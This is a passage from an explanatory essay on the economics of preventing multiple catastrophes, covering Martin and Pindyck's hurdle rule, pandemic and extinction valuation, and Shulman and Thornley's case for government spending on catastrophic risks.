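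The hurdle for catastrophe 2 rises because averting catastrophe 1 removes background risk. As the American Economic Association's summary puts it, after "breathing a sigh of relief" about climate change, society would be a little less willing to pay for asteroid defence. Martin and Pindyck attribute the rise partly to the cost of the first project, which leaves people poorer, so a further tax hurts more. But poorer people also gain more from avoiding another loss, and in this model the two effects cancel. The cost, K₁, therefore doesn't appear in the hurdle, which would be just as high if averting catastrophe 1 were free.

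Many small catastrophes can also crowd out a large one. Suppose η is 4 and there are many small catastrophes, each worth 1% of consumption to avert and costing 0.5%. Averting a large catastrophe at a cost of 5% is then justified only if it is worth at least about 8.7%, because the same 5% would avert about ten small ones.

### Why the best single project can be a bad start

Choosing the best single project and then asking whether to add another can fail. Martin and Pindyck show this with an example of one large catastrophe and two identical smaller ones. At η = 2, averting the large one is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Averting either smaller one is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

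| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Large only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Large and one small | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Both small | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |

Somebody who can avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one. If they then considered the others one at a time, they would also avert one small catastrophe, bringing V to 1.39, and stop there because averting the other would lower V to 1.37. They would miss the best choice, which is to avert both small catastrophes and accept the large one. If all the costs and benefits were small enough, however, society should avert all three.

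In this example, working down a list of benefit-cost ratios would give the right pair, because the ratio of B to K is 2.4 for each small catastrophe and 2 for the large one. The example therefore doesn't prove what Pindyck told an MIT Sloan conference in Santiago, that one can't simply calculate the ratios and go down the list.

A footnote in the paper gives a better example. One catastrophe has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4 (a ratio of 20), and another has a B of 36 and a K of 4 (a ratio of 9). Averting only the second gives the highest V, 7.4, despite its lower ratio. Averting only the first, or both, gives 6.4. But at η = 2, these values of K correspond to prevention costs of 29% and 80% of consumption, and few real proposals would cost nearly that much.

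The ratios become more useful when society can reduce a risk by any amount. Cutting an arrival rate by a fraction p gives a benefit of p × B. Martin and Pindyck suggest a cost rule in which reducing a risk in two steps costs the same as reducing it all at once. Under that rule, society should rank catastrophes by B ÷ log(1 + K), completely avert those above a hurdle, partially reduce the risk of at most one (barring exact ties) and leave the rest alone. In the footnote's example, society would avert the catastrophe with the higher ratio and cut the risk of the other by 37%.

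Going down a list therefore works in this case. Each B is x ÷ R, and R is the same for every catastrophe, so the order of the list depends only on each catastrophe's own burden and cost. The other catastrophes determine only where to stop. Pindyck's warning applies most strongly to very large, all-or-nothing projects.

For such projects, the only general method is to calculate V for every combination of catastrophes to avert. Seven catastrophes have 128 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so the calculation is long, but a computer can do it easily. Three rules can shorten the search. Society should never avert a catastrophe if doing so costs more than society is willing to pay. If one catastrophe passes the ordinary test and has both the highest willingness to pay and the lowest cost, society should avert it. And if risk aversion is high enough, society should avert only the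 catastrophe with the highest value of (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − w).

At intermediate levels of risk aversion (η), the set of catastrophes that society should avert can change in odd ways. Martin and Pindyck drew random costs and benefits for eight catastrophes, including a "doomsday" event with a very high willingness to pay to avert it. At η = 5, society should avert only the doomsday event. At η = 4, it should avert two others instead, and at η = 3, it should avert three, again excluding the doomsday event. At lower values, the doomsday event is back in the set.

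### Seven catastrophes

To show how the method might work in practice, Martin and Pindyck apply it to seven catastrophes. They describe the size of losses with the loss parameter β, where the average loss is 1 ÷ (β + 1). The burden of a catastrophe is then:

x = λ(η − 1) ÷ (β − η + 1)

For climate, Martin and Pindyck start from studies surveyed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, which estimate a chance of around 5% to 10% of catastrophic warming, about 5 to 7 degrees Celsius, by the end of the century. Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on extreme climate risks, thought the chance was 10% or more. Martin and Pindyck choose a more pessimistic figure, 20% within 50 or 60 years, which gives a λ of 0.004. Estimates of the resulting loss of output range from 10% to 30%, and the middle of that range gives a β of 4. For the cost,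 they start with 2% of output for complying with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions, and double it to allow for a stricter target.

The "mega-virus" row is based on the influenza of 1918–19, which killed 3% to 5% of the world's population. Martin and Pindyck assumed that the next great pandemic would kill 3.5%, and treated this as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in consumption. The books and articles they consulted describe such a pandemic as likely but give no probability, so they assumed a λ of 0.02, or roughly a 20% chance in ten years. They also knew of no cost estimate for systems that could isolate infected travellers and produce vaccines quickly, so they made a "best guess" of 2% of output.

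Nuclear terrorism means the explosion of one or more bombs the size of Hiroshima's in major cities. In a 2004 book, Graham Allison put the chance of an attack on the United States at about 50% in ten years, which gives a λ of 0.07. Other writers put it at about 5%, which gives 0.005. Martin and Pindyck average the two rates and round the result to 0.04, so Allison's estimate accounts for most of the figure. They assume a million deaths, equivalent to a 1.5% fall in consumption, and a further 4% loss as trade shrinks and governments spend heavily to prevent another attack. They put the cost of prevention at 3% of consumption, which covers more intelligence work and the inspection of every shipping container that enters the country.

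Martin and Pindyck assume that bioterrorism is as likely as nuclear terrorism and costs as much to prevent, but does less damage. The data on floods, storms and earthquakes are much better and come from a study of natural disasters in 196 countries, though the 1% average loss is still partly a judgement. The study found a statistically significant effect on output ten years later only for the very largest disasters.

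The next table gives the results. For willingness to pay, Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, also give figures that ignore the other six dangers, shown here in brackets. The calculations use 2% a year for both g and δ.

| Catastrophe | λ | β | Cost τ | w at η = 2 | Avert? | w at η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 5 | 2% | 15.9% (12.5%) | Yes | 30.9% (14.5%) | Yes |
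| Climate | 0.004 | 4 | 4% | 4.8% (3.3%) | No | 18.0% (5.3%) | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 17 | 3% | 8.6% (6.3%) | Yes | 14.1% (3.7%) | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 32 | 3% | 4.7% (3.2%) | Yes | 7.9% (1.8%) | No |
| Floods | 0.17 | 100 | 2% | 6.1% (4.3%) | Yes | 9.6% (2.2%) | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 100 | 2% | 5.1% (3.5%) | Yes | 8.2% (1.8%) | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 100 | 1% | 1.1% (0.8%) | No | 2.0% (0.4%) | No |

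When the other dangers are still present, willingness to pay exceeds the cost in every row at both values of η, so all seven projects would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But under the rule for V, society should avert only five catastrophes at η = 2 and four at η = 4.

At η = 2, climate has a B of 0.050 and a K of 0.042, so its ratio of B to K is about 1.21. The Bs of the five chosen catastrophes add up to 0.45, which makes the hurdle 1.45, so climate's ratio is too low.

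Averting all seven would still be much better than doing nothing. At η = 2, it would leave people worse off than the best choice by the equivalent of a permanent loss of about 0.9% of consumption, compared with 22% for doing nothing. At η = 4, the figures are about 1.9% and 34%. With these inputs, acting on the largest dangers matters much more than leaving out exactly the right ones.

### Why climate drops out and comes back

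The American Economic Association says that climate change is not worth averting at η = 2 because a climate catastrophe is relatively unlikely. But climate change is also the most expensive of the seven catastrophes to avert. If the cost were 3.3% of consumption instead of 4%, averting it would be worthwhile.

Higher risk aversion gives severe losses more weight, which raises the value of prevention. But in a growing economy it also gives future losses less weight, because they will fall on richer people. Ignoring catastrophes, R is δ + (η − 1)g, which is 4% at η = 2 and 8% at η = 4. Doubling R roughly halves the value of averting a steady stream of small losses.

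For bioterrorism, which removes 3% of consumption on average, the lower weight on the future matters more. Ignoring the other dangers reduces willingness to pay from 3.2% to 1.8%, well below the 3% cost. For climate change, the extra weight on severe losses matters more, and willingness to pay rises from 3.3% to 5.3%.

The average loss from a climate catastrophe is 20%, but in the model a single one can be much worse. The chance that a catastrophe cuts consumption by more than half is (1/2)^β, which is 1 in 16 for climate and about 1 in 4 billion for bioterrorism. At η = 4, halving consumption makes utility eight times as bad. Climate and bioterrorism have almost the same burden at η = 2, but at η = 4 the burden of climate is nearly three times that of bioterrorism.

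Climate's return therefore depends heavily on the assumed spread of losses. If every climate catastrophe cost exactly 20%, its burden at η = 4 would be less than a third as large, and society should leave climate alone at that value too. Society should also leave it alone if we keep the spread but lower the average loss from a fifth to a sixth. Martin and Pindyck chose β to match an average loss, and their climate evidence doesn't measure how often the loss would be two or three times the average.

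With the same inputs but η = 1, the value the British Treasury uses, all seven catastrophes are worth averting. Climate change drops off the list by η = 2, is still off it at η = 3 and returns at about η = 3.4. Greater risk aversion can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for climate policy, depending on the starting value of η.

### When a separate test is good enough

The figures in brackets give the same choices as the full rule, so an analyst who assessed each catastrophe without knowing about the other six would have chosen correctly in every case. At η = 2, the figures exceed the cost for the five catastrophes that society should avert and fall short of it for climate and earthquakes. At η = 4, they exceed the cost only for the mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods.

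This is only partly luck. Averting other catastrophes reduces the value of averting a pandemic, but never below its value in a world where pandemics are the only danger. If preventing pandemics is worth the cost in that world, it belongs in the best set whatever else society does. So in this model, evaluating a project separately, as if the other dangers didn't exist, can lead society to reject it wrongly but not to approve it wrongly.

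Martin and Pindyck complain that economists study climate policy in isolation, which they call misleading. In their model, a study that ignores other catastrophes understates what climate policy is worth, so a favourable result would still hold if the study included them, but an unfavourable one might not. Valuing each project as though all the other dangers will remain, and then approving all the projects together, overstates their combined worth.

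That also helps with a practical worry raised by the American Economic Association, which asks whether governments would have to consider even the most outlandish disasters before acting against any of them, and says that a full accounting might be prohibitively difficult. Governments would need one only for projects near the margin, such as the one for storms, which misses the hurdle at η = 4 by about 2%. They could skip it for projects that clear the hurdle on their own, such as the mega-virus programme, which is worth more than six times its cost at both values of η.

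### How much depends on the assumptions

The interdependence disappears when η equals 1. In this case, which economists call log utility, losing a given percentage of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount whether people are rich or poor. Background risk then doesn't affect the value of prevention, and society should avert every catastrophe for which willingness to pay exceeds the cost of averting it.

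It also disappears if benefits and costs are both changes in growth. Suppose that averting a catastrophe lowers the growth rate by τ every year, instead of taking a fixed share of consumption. The project then changes R by x − (η − 1)τ whatever else society does, so each project can be judged on its own. Martin and Pindyck think this is a much less reasonable way to describe costs. That seems right for vaccine factories or container inspections, which take a share of income each year. It is less obviously right for a policy that restricts research or investment, since its main cost might be slower growth.

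The interdependence is stronger if prevention costs a fixed sum of money. In the model, each tax is a share of what remains, so a poorer society pays less for the same protection. In the example with two dates, averting both catastrophes at 35% each leaves people with 42% of their consumption. If the two taxes added up to 70% instead, people would keep only 30%, and welfare would be −6.7, worse than the −5 from doing nothing. With costs like these, a project worth doing on its own might not be worth doing alongside others.

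The formula for burdens also requires β to be greater than η − 1 for every catastrophe. Otherwise the chance of losing nearly everything is large enough to make expected welfare infinitely negative. The climate row has a β of 4, so η must be below 5. The burdens add up, and with all seven rows included, R reaches zero at an η of about 4.3. The model therefore stops working inside the range of η that Martin and Pindyck draw on. At η = 4, R is already down to 1.5%, compared with 8% in a world without catastrophes, and small changes in the inputs have large effects.

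Martin and Pindyck also leave out some dangers, including nuclear war, asteroids and gamma-ray bursts. Including a danger that society can't prevent would lower R and make the remaining projects more attractive, so omitting it makes the best set look too small. Martin and Pindyck call their numbers "speculative and largely illustrative", say that some readers will disagree with them, and present the theory as their main contribution.

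### Partial prevention, linked risks and bonanzas

Few dangers can be removed entirely, but the model can also handle partial prevention. To analyse a policy that halves the risk of a pandemic, Martin and Pindyck split pandemics into two types, each with half the arrival rate, and treat the policy as eliminating one type. The utility benefit is half as large, but willingness to pay falls by less than half. At η = 4, society would pay 31% of consumption to end the risk of a mega-virus and about 21% to halve it.

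A single policy may also reduce several dangers. If the same measures would stop both nuclear and biological attacks, the two can count as one catastrophe with a combined arrival rate, a mixture of losses and a single cost. The table doesn't combine catastrophes this way, although some of their costs overlap. Both terrorism rows include surveillance and intelligence, and both the bioterrorism and mega-virus rows include rapid vaccine production. At η = 4, bioterrorism would be worth averting if sharing these expenses brought its extra cost below about 1.9% of consumption.

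The rule also applies to good events, which Martin and Pindyck call bonanzas. Their example is basic research that raises the chance of a discovery that permanently increases consumption. Benefits still add and costs still multiply, so the rule could in principle rank research projects and disaster prevention on the same list.

### Prevention that takes time

In the original model, society decides once what to prevent, and each danger it chooses to avert disappears immediately. This describes climate policy poorly, because greenhouse gases build up and decay over a long time. Martin and Pindyck also assume a constant arrival rate for a climate catastrophe, but say the rate will more likely rise.

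Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, change both assumptions. They make the danger depend on something that policy can alter gradually, such as the amount of pollution in the air or the state of medical knowledge. For pollution, the chance of a catastrophe rises in proportion to the accumulated stock, which grows with new emissions and decays by a fixed share each year. At every date, society decides how much to spend on reducing emissions. In the long run, the best policy may be to eliminate the danger, reduce it partially or ignore it.

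An example with invented numbers shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose each catastrophe halves consumption permanently, η is 2, the discount rate is 4%, income doesn't grow, and ending all emissions costs 2% of income. If ending emissions removed the danger at once, it would be worth the cost whenever the yearly chance of a catastrophe was above 0.08%. Now suppose the danger falls only as past pollution decays, at 1% a year. Tsur and Zemel's conditions then imply that society should end emissions completely only if the yearly chance would otherwise settle above about 0.41%. Between about 0.34% and 0.41% it should reduce them partially, and below about 0.34% it should do nothing. The threshold for ending emissions completely is about five times as high because people pay now for a reduction in risk that comes later.

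In the published version, Tsur and Zemel describe the best long-run policy in terms of the damage each threat does, how strongly its hazard responds to the stock, and how fast the stock decays naturally. A ranking by λ, β and τ leaves out the last two. Two dangers with the same arrival rate, average loss and cost could therefore warrant different policies if one responds to spending within a year and the other only after decades.

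Martin and Pindyck also extended the model to treat deaths separately from lost consumption, in work that led to a 2021 article in the *Economic Journal*. The original version counts only lost consumption, so they had to enter pandemic deaths as an equivalent loss of income. In the later version, a pandemic can kill part of the population without making the survivors poorer.

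## Counting deaths, from pandemics to extinction

The influenza of 1918–19 killed 4% to 5% of the people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on what the survivors consumed. In a model that counts only consumption per person, such a pandemic would appear almost harmless. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), the working paper behind their 2021 article, Martin and Pindyck also count the deaths, using the value of a statistical life to convert them into lost consumption.

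Studies usually put the value of a statistical life at between 3 and 10 times what a person consumes in a lifetime. Martin and Pindyck call this multiple s and mostly use 7, which is about the average. The average American consumed about $41,000 in 2017, or roughly $1.6 million over a lifetime, so an s of 7 makes a life worth about $11 million. One study, of airbags and used-car prices, found a value of $9 million to $11 million, but another, of soldiers deciding whether to re-enlist, found only $3 million to $4 million.

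### A pandemic that kills 3.5%

In their 2015 ranking, Martin and Pindyck treated a pandemic that kills 3.5% of the population as a 17.5% fall in consumption, five times the death rate. That multiple comes from an s of 6.

With η at 2, a person with normal consumption has a welfare of −1. For small changes around that level, losing 1% of consumption lowers welfare by 0.01, so a death that costs six times a person's consumption lowers welfare by 6, to −7. If 3.5% of people die and the rest live as before, average welfare is:

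(0.965 × −1) + (0.035 × −7) = −1.21

To produce the same average without any deaths, everyone's consumption would have to fall to 1 ÷ 1.21, or about 0.826. The pandemic is therefore as bad as a 17.4% fall in consumption, almost exactly five times 3.5%. In general, if a share φ of the population dies:

equivalent fall in consumption = 1 − [1 + s(η − 1)φ]^(1/(1−η))

The multiple changes with the inputs. With s at 7, Martin and Pindyck find that a pandemic that kills 5% of the population is equivalent to a 26% fall in consumption when η is 2 and a 21% fall when η is 4. If it kills 10%, the equivalent falls are 41% and 31%.

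Using a fixed multiple had a large effect on the ranking in the 2015 paper. That paper assumed that consumption losses varied widely around the 17.5% average, and high risk aversion gives the worst losses enormous weight. In the later model, each death lowers welfare by the same amount however many other people die, so a wider spread of death tolls around the same average does not increase the expected welfare loss.

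The later formula gives a lower willingness to pay to prevent the pandemic in the 2015 table. With the same 2% yearly chance, average death rate, growth and time preference, an s of 6 and no other dangers, it gives 9.4% of consumption at η = 2 and 4.7% at η = 4. The 2015 formula gives 12.5% and 14.5% when it also ignores the other dangers. Preventing the pandemic is still worth more than the assumed cost of 2%, but at η = 4 it is now worth slightly less than preventing a climate catastrophe, which is worth 5.3%.

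### Paying 10% to avoid pandemics

For their main estimate, Martin and Pindyck assume that a major pandemic strikes once every 50 years on average and kills 4% of the population. They set η at 3, s at 7 and the time preference rate at 5%, with consumption per person growing by 2% a year and population by 1%. If pandemics are the only danger, willingness to pay follows from:

(1 − w)^(η−1) = (ρ + m) ÷ (ρ + m × [1 + s(η − 1)])

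Here m is the share of the population that pandemics kill in an average year, which is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008. The discount rate ρ is δ − n + g(η − 1), where n is population growth, and equals 0.08 here. The right-hand side is 0.0808 ÷ 0.092, or 0.878. Its square root is 0.937, so society would give up about 6.3% of consumption.

The rest comes from background risk. Using data from 36 countries since 1870, Martin and Pindyck add economic slumps that arrive every 13 years on average and cut consumption by about 12%. This subtracts about 0.030 from both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, which raises willingness to pay to about 9.5%, which they report as around 10%. If pandemics come twice as often and slumps are more frequent but smaller, willingness to pay is 18%.

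About a third of the willingness to pay comes from the threat of slumps. That share is probably too high, because the model treats every slump as permanent, while Martin and Pindyck cite evidence that countries regain about half of the lost output on average. But the model also assumes that a pandemic leaves survivors no poorer. Martin and Pindyck, who were revising the paper during Covid-19, acknowledged that a serious pandemic can damage the economy too.

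A more basic problem is the value of life. At an s of 7, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. That price makes sense for small risks, but a whole country couldn't pay it to save everybody. Martin and Pindyck accept this and repeat the calculation with an s of 2 or 3. Willingness to pay is still 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion. The conclusion that the country spends too little is much less shaky than the 10% figure.

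Benefits this large also affect the choice of other projects. In an earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Pindyck and Martin (2017) warn that preventing a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change. The simple 2015 rule for choosing the best set of projects does not work when some catastrophes kill people, so an analyst has to calculate welfare separately for every combination.

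### When everybody dies

The usual welfare formula puts no limit on the cost of losing all consumption. If extinction counts as such a loss, its expected cost is infinite at any probability above zero. A 1-in-10 chance of extinction and a 1-in-a-trillion chance would then both rank first, and society would have to give up almost everything to remove either one.

But people drive cars and take dangerous jobs for extra pay, which implies they put a finite value on staying alive. The usual solution is to give death a welfare of zero and add a constant to the welfare of the living. With η at 2 and s at 7, the welfare of a living person becomes 8 − 1/c, which is 7 at normal consumption, so death lowers welfare by 7. Robert Hall and Charles Jones used such a constant to study health spending, and Jones's models of AI risk also depend on it.

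Martin and Pindyck leave out the constant and give death a welfare of −8 instead of 0. This doesn't change the result, because only the difference in welfare between being alive and being dead matters. Death is then as bad as losing 87.5% of consumption at η = 2 or, by their formula, 64% at η = 4 (they print 58%). If everybody dies, the loss is the same for each person, so it is finite.

However, this makes the scale unreliable for comparing extinction with extreme poverty. Martin and Pindyck say that most people would much rather live on a quarter of their normal consumption than die. But at η = 4, their formula would rank a permanent 75% fall in everybody's consumption as worse than extinction. They mention, but don't use, a welfare function by Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch that might help because it stays finite at every level of consumption.

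If people care only about their own survival, the value of a statistical life is a reasonable guide to what they would pay to avoid a small risk of extinction. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction is a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for each person, no matter how many others would die too. The measure would overstate what people would pay to avoid certain death, because they can't pay more than they have. One study that Martin and Pindyck cite estimates the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but puts the amount people would pay to avoid certain death at only $447,000.

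### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this reasoning to argue that the US government should spend far more on catastrophic risks even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so the term includes disasters short of extinction.

The probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war over the next century. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is steady. At least five-ninths of the world's population would die in such a catastrophe, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

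Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics refer to events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. People might survive some of these events, for example if AI took permanent control without killing everyone, so treating the 10% as the chance of extinction may overstate the deaths. The 3% excludes engineered pandemics from which humanity could recover, even one that killed 5 billion people.

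Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, arms control, AI safety research and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%.

That would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it would save an expected 181,500 lives. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, or about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

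Most of these inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5. With the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio exceeds 20.

The size of the reduction is the weakest input. The assumption is that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This makes the number easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the total. That seems achievable, but nobody has measured the actual reduction.

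A ratio for the whole package is also a poor guide to which risk should come first. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $299 billion is for biological threats and about $10 billion is for AI. With their cautious inputs, the AI spending would pay for itself if it removed about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk, while the biological spending would have to remove about 15% of the risk from engineered pandemics.

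But the biological part of the package, which costs about $30 billion a year, can also be justified by the risk of another pandemic like Covid-19. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

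### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, consider this an enormous loss because so many people might otherwise live good lives (e.g. Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020).

Matheny's *Reducing the risk of human extinction* (2007) applied this idea to asteroids by counting the value of all future human lives. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, he assumed a defence system would be 50% effective. The Lifeboat Foundation, which had Matheny on its advisory board, gives his result as about $2.50 per year of life saved. American researchers often judge medical treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life.

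RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) also quotes Matheny's conclusion that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity were going to die out within a generation. This is close to the $12 billion expected yearly loss that Posner's figures give for a 2-kilometre asteroid. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone strikes so rarely that it would account for only about 60 to 120 expected deaths a year, so most of the $16 billion to $32 billion probably comes from smaller strikes.

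The same article also gives a much larger figure for the cost of extinction, $150 quintillion, by valuing each present and future life at $50,000. On that basis, spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike would make economic sense. The article calls this preposterous, since it is more than nine times the world economy. But $750 trillion implies a yearly strike probability of 1 in 200,000. At the 1 in 100 million that Posner used for a 10-kilometre asteroid, the sum falls to $1.5 trillion, which is still very large but less absurd.

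### How future people change the order

Suppose a world of 8 billion people faces two risks. Risk A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10% of the population, and Risk B has a 1-in-50,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Risk A causes 800,000 expected deaths a year (800 million × 1/1,000), and Risk B causes 160,000 (8 billion × 1/50,000). If only people now alive count, A is five times as bad.

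If we also count the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, the loss from B grows with their number. The loss from A stays the same, assuming humanity fully recovers from it.

| Future people counted | Expected lives lost a year to A | Expected lives lost a year to B | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 160,000 | A |
| 8 billion (Posner's doubling) | 800,000 | 320,000 | A |
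| 32 billion | 800,000 | 800,000 | Equal |
| 100 billion | 800,000 | 2.2 million | B |
| 200 trillion | 800,000 | 4 billion | B |

The order reverses at 32 billion future people, four times the present population. The last row comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which assumes that extinction would eliminate 10 quadrillion years of life, equal to 200 trillion lives of 50 years each. On that assumption, B is about 5,000 times as bad as A, and no plausible correction to the probabilities would make A worse than B.

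The assumption of full recovery matters just as much. If one in 50 catastrophes like A eventually led to extinction, A would contribute as much extinction risk as B and would be worse than B however many future people we counted. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other dangers.

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) include extinction in a model of climate policy in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*. They say the main trade-off may then be between present consumption and the existence of future generations. They compare policies under "number-dampened" rules, which multiply average welfare by a factor that depends on population. If the factor is the square root of population, a hundred times as many people count for only ten times as much.

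A preference for large populations favours the most ambitious climate policy, and low aversion to inequality usually does too. Higher aversion can work either way, because it makes a sacrifice by the current generation count for less but also makes preventing a later extinction less valuable. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020), a working paper on the same problem, reports that extinction risk affects the preferred policy more than ordinary climate damage does. Martin and Pindyck's 2015 estimate for climate counts only lost output, so it leaves out extinction risk, the main consideration in this model. But the chance that warming would cause extinction is very hard to estimate.

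### Discounting future lives

Most future people would live a long time from now, so even a small time preference rate greatly reduces their weight. Suppose 100 million people would be born every year for as long as humanity lasts. At a time preference rate of δ, together they count as much as 100 million ÷ δ people today. The British Treasury's 0.5% gives 20 billion, and the 2% in Martin and Pindyck's 2015 calculations gives 5 billion. Both are below 32 billion, so A remains the worse risk. B is worse only if δ is below about 0.31%.

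Some economists, including Nicholas Stern, argue on ethical grounds that δ should be zero. If δ is 2% a year, one death today counts as much as about 20,000 deaths in 500 years, and a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to value their life so much less. Discounting may be justified in a public budget on the grounds that it should reflect the preferences of the people who pay for it, who generally prefer earlier benefits, but this doesn't show that later deaths are less bad.

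A better reason to give the distant future less weight is that humanity may not last that long. Shulman and Thornley use a 17% risk of catastrophe per century, or about 0.19% a year. If every such catastrophe caused extinction and the risk never changed, we could expect about 54 billion future people. B would still be worse than A, but only by about half. To expect 200 trillion people, we would have to assume that the yearly risk soon falls to about 1 in 2 million.

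Here, other threats of extinction lower the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a different one might end humanity soon afterwards anyway. Background risk has the opposite effect in Martin and Pindyck's model.

### People who might never exist

Discounting aside, many people doubt that those who are never born lose anything. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone now alive, which makes it little worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. In the paper's survey, as Shulman and Thornley report it, only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the questions drew attention to long-term consequences, and to 77% when people had to assume that future life would be much better than today's. These answers suggest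 that many people hold no firm view, though they don't settle the ethical question.

Economic data can't settle how to value lives that are never lived. The value of a statistical life measures how much worse it is to die than to go on living, but doesn't compare either with never having lived. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) gave every person negative welfare, so natural population growth made society worse off. They said this was consistent with the views of environmentalists. In the 2020 version of the paper, they point out that adding a large enough constant to each person's welfare would reverse the result. They take no position because no observation can determine the constant.

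Extinction is a very large loss even if future people are not counted. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that if all 7.6 billion people then alive had died at once, they would have lost 247 billion years of life, an average of 32.5 years each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a loss about 40,000 times larger, and the difference matters for their results.

They suppose that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of ordinary biological disasters by 20% and the risk of extinction by 1%. They use three models to estimate the chance of extinction. The next table repeats their calculation with only the 247 billion years.

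| What the spending prevents | Cost per life-year with future people | Cost per life-year without them |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 | $250,000 to $2.5 million | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, model 1 | $0.13 to $5 | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Extinction, model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $1.3 million to $65 million |
| Extinction, model 3 | $18 to $50 | $730,000 to $2 million |

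In every model, preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing ordinary disasters if future people are counted. If they are not, it is clearly more cost-effective only in model 1, about as cost-effective in model 3 and mostly less cost-effective in model 2. So anyone who gives no weight to possible people needs fairly good estimates of the probability of extinction before prioritizing its prevention.

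### Very small probabilities

If 200 trillion future lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 200,000 lives in expectation. By that count, a project with almost no chance of making a difference could be better than one that would certainly save 100,000 people. Shulman and Thornley call this problem overshooting. The argument from future generations supports spending more to reduce the risk of catastrophes, but it also supports extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could sustain those sacrifices.

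They also criticise analyses, such as Matheny's, that include future generations in the benefits and then compare the result with an ordinary spending threshold. Governments set such thresholds for benefits to living patients. Counting future generations makes asteroid defence, at $2.50 per life-year, look far cheaper than a medical treatment, but if governments funded everything that passed on these terms, most voters would object to the cost.

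A longtermist could reply that the main dangers aren't so improbable. A 1.85% chance of global catastrophe in a decade is higher than many risks that governments already regulate, and the case for reducing it doesn't depend on multiplying a minute probability by an astronomical number. This is a good reply for AI or engineered pandemics, if the estimates are anywhere near right, but not for large asteroids, where the probability is tiny.

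Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and that this would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist policy. Governments would fund the best projects under either policy, and later projects achieve less because they overlap with earlier ones. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better detection would halve the second. Whichever is done first would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other would then cut it by only 0.25.

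The main exception is a project such as a refuge, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save few people now alive, so it has little value in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would add to that value whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, so future people would count only as much as living people want them to. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

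## The case against a single scale

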